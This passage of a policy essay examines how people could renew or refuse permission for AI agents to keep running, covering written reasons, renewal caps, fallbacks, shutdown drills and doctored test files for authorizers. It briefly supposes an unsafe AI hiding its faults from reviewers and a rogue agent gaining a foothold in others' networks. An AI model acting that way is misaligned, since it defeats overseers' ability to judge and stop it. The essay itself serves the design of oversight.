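Requiring written reasons makes it awkward to sign without having looked. The authorizer could write down what she examined, what has changed since last time, and what finding would have led her to refuse. A 2000 laboratory study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to rely uncritically on a computer. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to explain a decision produces careful thought mainly when people know beforehand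 that they will have to explain it and don't know what their audience wants to hear. An authorizer who writes for a manager she knows wants the system kept running meets only the first condition, so someone outside the company should read her reasons.

Written reasons can still turn into boilerplate, as with the notices renewing the Iran emergency, and an AI system can now draft an explanation that looks thoughtful in seconds. A reader could compare each explanation with the previous one and ask the authorizer which page of the file she relied on.

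### Limits on renewals and rising standards

One way to reduce the influence of past approvals is to cap the number of renewals. After eight quarterly renewals, for example, permission would end and the company would have to apply as if the system had never run.

People tend to find ways around such caps when stopping would hurt someone. The American H-1B visa for skilled workers has a six-year limit, but workers waiting in the queue for permanent residence can keep extending their visas. An AI company could also make a small change to a system, call it new and restart the count. A cap also creates a last term, when good behavior can no longer earn the system a renewal.

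Replacing the person who authorizes renewal would disrupt users less. Under US law, the lead partner on a public company's audit must step down after five years, so that someone new examines the accounts. But newcomers know less. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client. If two people have to sign each renewal, a company could replace them in alternate years, so that one of them always knows the system's history.

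A rising standard of proof would instead make each renewal, or each year's renewals, harder to obtain than the last. Such a standard can be much less strict than it sounds. Suppose an authorizer begins 90 percent confident that a system is safe, and an unsafe system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a visible incident each quarter. Four quarters without an incident would raise her confidence to 96 percent, so a standard that rose from 90 to 95 percent after a year would require only an uneventful year. If an unsafe system could hide its faults, that year would not be evidence of safety, but she might still count it.

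As a system spreads, the harm it could do (H) grows, but so does the cost of stopping it (C), because more people depend on it. If both double, the best standard for renewal, H/(H + C), stays the same. The standard should rise when H grows faster than C, as it probably does when an agent gains the power to make payments. It therefore makes more sense to raise the standard when a system gains new powers than to raise it on a fixed schedule.

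### Whether the authorizer can afford to refuse

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to process claims. Renewing an unsafe agent would cost $9 million, and stopping a safe one would also cost $9 million because nobody else can do the work. The authorizer should then renew if she thinks the agent is more than 50 percent likely to be safe. If stopping a safe agent would cost $81 million, she should renew even when she thinks the agent is 85 percent likely to be unsafe. Hardly any evidence in the agent's file could then lead her to refuse.

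Now suppose the insurer has trained staff and a tested weaker model ready to take over, so that stopping costs only $1 million. The same authorizer should then require 90 percent confidence. The fallback changes her decision more than most rules for reviewing the file could. A renewal application should therefore include proof that the fallback works, and a company without a fallback should expect a shorter permission or none.

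Refusing is also easier if it isn't all or nothing. An authorizer could have graded choices like those in the AI Kill Switch Act, such as renewing an agent without its power to make payments. She might pick a mild restriction every time to avoid a hard decision, so a rule could allow only one restricted renewal, after which she must either approve the system in full or let it lapse.

Companies can't be sure a fallback works unless they use it. The campaign group ControlAI proposes regular drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. *An AI 'Kill Switch'* compares the drills to the test messages that Washington and Moscow exchange every hour over their emergency hotline. A service that aims to be available 99.99 percent of the time can be down for 52.56 minutes a year, according to Google's *Embracing Risk*,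 so ten minutes of drills would use about a fifth of that allowance. A service aiming for 99.999 percent can be down for only about five minutes a year, so the drills would exceed its allowance.

A five-minute shutdown is enough to show that a company can stop and restart its system, but not to test a fallback, since most people would simply wait. Real stoppages, such as the O2 outage and the suspension of Claude Fable 5, can last from hours to weeks. Shutting down every system at once also removes the weaker models that users might switch to. Longer drills for one system at a time, lasting an hour in the first year and a full working day in the second, would show whether staff can do the work without it.

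Google deliberately takes down Chubby, an internal service that many of its other programs rely on, in any quarter when the service hasn't failed enough to use up its downtime allowance. These outages expose programs that depend on Chubby never failing, soon after someone introduces the dependence. An equivalent for an AI agent would be a shutdown drill in any quarter when the agent hadn't already stopped for another reason.

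Even a perfect drill can't rehearse everything that refusing renewal involves. One critic of the Kill Switch Act told Computer Weekly that killing a rogue agent does not remove any foothold it may already have gained in someone else's network. He also complained that nobody has defined what happens if a false alarm takes down something critical. Drills and fallbacks help more with the second problem than the first.

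### A schedule for one agent

Suppose a large retailer uses an AI agent to approve refunds and supplier payments. Each day, someone on duty sends a heartbeat, a signal that keeps the agent running, with a four-hour grace period if it is late. Every 91 days, an authorizer reviews a file and either signs a new permission or lets the old one lapse. Twice a year, a test manager gives her a doctored file before the real one to test her review.

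The doctored file has to replace the real one, because the authorizer would recognize a fifth review in the year as a fake. The test manager might start with the genuine file and add false evidence that the agent split large payments to stay below a limit. Once the authorizer has decided, the manager tells her about the test and gives her the genuine file, just as an airport screener sees the bag again without the planted bomb. Her signature on a doctored file must not renew the agent's permission to run, so the checker could require a second signature from the test manager, who knows which files are genuine.

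With quarterly reviews, if the agent becomes dangerous at a random moment, the expected delay before a refusal, excluding the grace period, is 56 days for a *q* of 0.9, 137 days for 0.5, and 258 days for 0.3. That is slow even with a careful authorizer. Monthly reviews would have a shorter expected delay than quarterly reviews with a *q* of 0.9 if their own *q* stayed above about 0.43, so the retailer should choose quarterly reviews only if monthly ones would become much more superficial. It would also need an immediate review whenever the agent gained a new tool or model.

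Two planted cases a year are too few to estimate *q* well. An authorizer who catches only half of bad files would still refuse both planted ones a quarter of the time. The table gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each possible result.

| Doctored files refused | Range for *q* | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.16 to 1 | 46 to 530 days |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 46 days to decades |
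| 0 of 2 | 0 to 0.84 | 63 days to forever |

To be 95 percent confident that her *q* is at least 0.8, the retailer would need to see her refuse 14 doctored files in a row, which would take seven years. Airports have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends aggregating data to get a large enough sample. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is adequate for a first impression, but they recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for a screener. At the retailer's rate, an authorizer would take 50 years to see 100 planted files.

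Pooling test results across companies makes them useful much sooner. If 30 authorizers at different companies each face two doctored files a year, and together refuse 48 of the 60, their average *q* is 0.8, give or take about 0.1. Each authorizer's pair of results also helps show how much the authorizers differ. About ten should refuse exactly one of their two files if all 30 have a *q* of 0.8, but none will if 24 catch everything and six catch nothing.

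A regulator or industry body would have to run the pool, since few companies have 30 authorizers. It should use the results to judge the procedure, for example by checking whether authorizers catch less after reading an AI-written summary, and shouldn't punish an individual for one miss. Even with 15 authorizers in each group, a year of tests would reliably detect only a large difference between the groups, perhaps 30 percentage points. The organizer would also need to replace the shared files often, because authorizers talk to one another.

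The test manager could get more data from each file by planting several faults and counting how many the authorizer finds. But this count wouldn't measure whether the authorizer refuses renewal, since someone could list five problems and still renew a dangerous agent.

### How the remedies can backfire

Planted cases can damage trust. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy tested whether its staff would fall for a fraudulent message by emailing them a false promise of a $650 holiday bonus, and it apologized after an outcry. Such tests also don't always teach people much. In a 15-month study at a company with more than 14,000 employees, Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun (2022) found that training people who fell for simulated phishing emails did not make them more resilient, and may have made them more vulnerable.

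An authorizer may also learn that alarming files are usually fake. If one genuine file in a hundred deserved refusal, the retailer's authorizer would see a genuine bad file about once in 25 years, and 50 doctored ones in the same time. This wouldn't necessarily lower *q*, because she should refuse both kinds. But a genuine bad file also calls for preserving evidence and warning other companies, and she might skip those steps if she expected the file to be a test. She should follow them until somebody tells her that it was. Authorizers should know that tests are part of the job, as airport screeners know that some images are planted.

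A quota for refusals would be a cruder way to prevent rubber-stamping. Suppose an authorizer has to refuse at least five of every 100 systems. If only two are unsafe, she must also refuse three safe ones, and will probably choose those whose owners complain least. If ten are unsafe, the quota gives her a reason to stop looking after five. A company could also submit abandoned systems for her to refuse. Checking a random sample of her approvals would push her to review carefully without dictating how many systems she refuses.

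Heavier reviews give companies a reason to avoid them. The NRC's controls are strictest for the two most dangerous categories of radioactive material. In the 2016 test, one of GAO's fictitious companies got a license for a category 3 quantity just below the category 2 threshold. It then got sellers to commit to supplying several such quantities, which together reached category 2. A company could do the same with AI by splitting a powerful agent into several agents, each weak enough to escape the substantive review.

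The defense is to add up everything one owner holds. GAO recommended that the NRC include category 3 sources in its national tracking system, and that sellers confirm a buyer's license with regulators before transferring any. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on a draft rule for these sources, so it didn't go forward. As of March 2026, GAO had recorded no change in the NRC's position.
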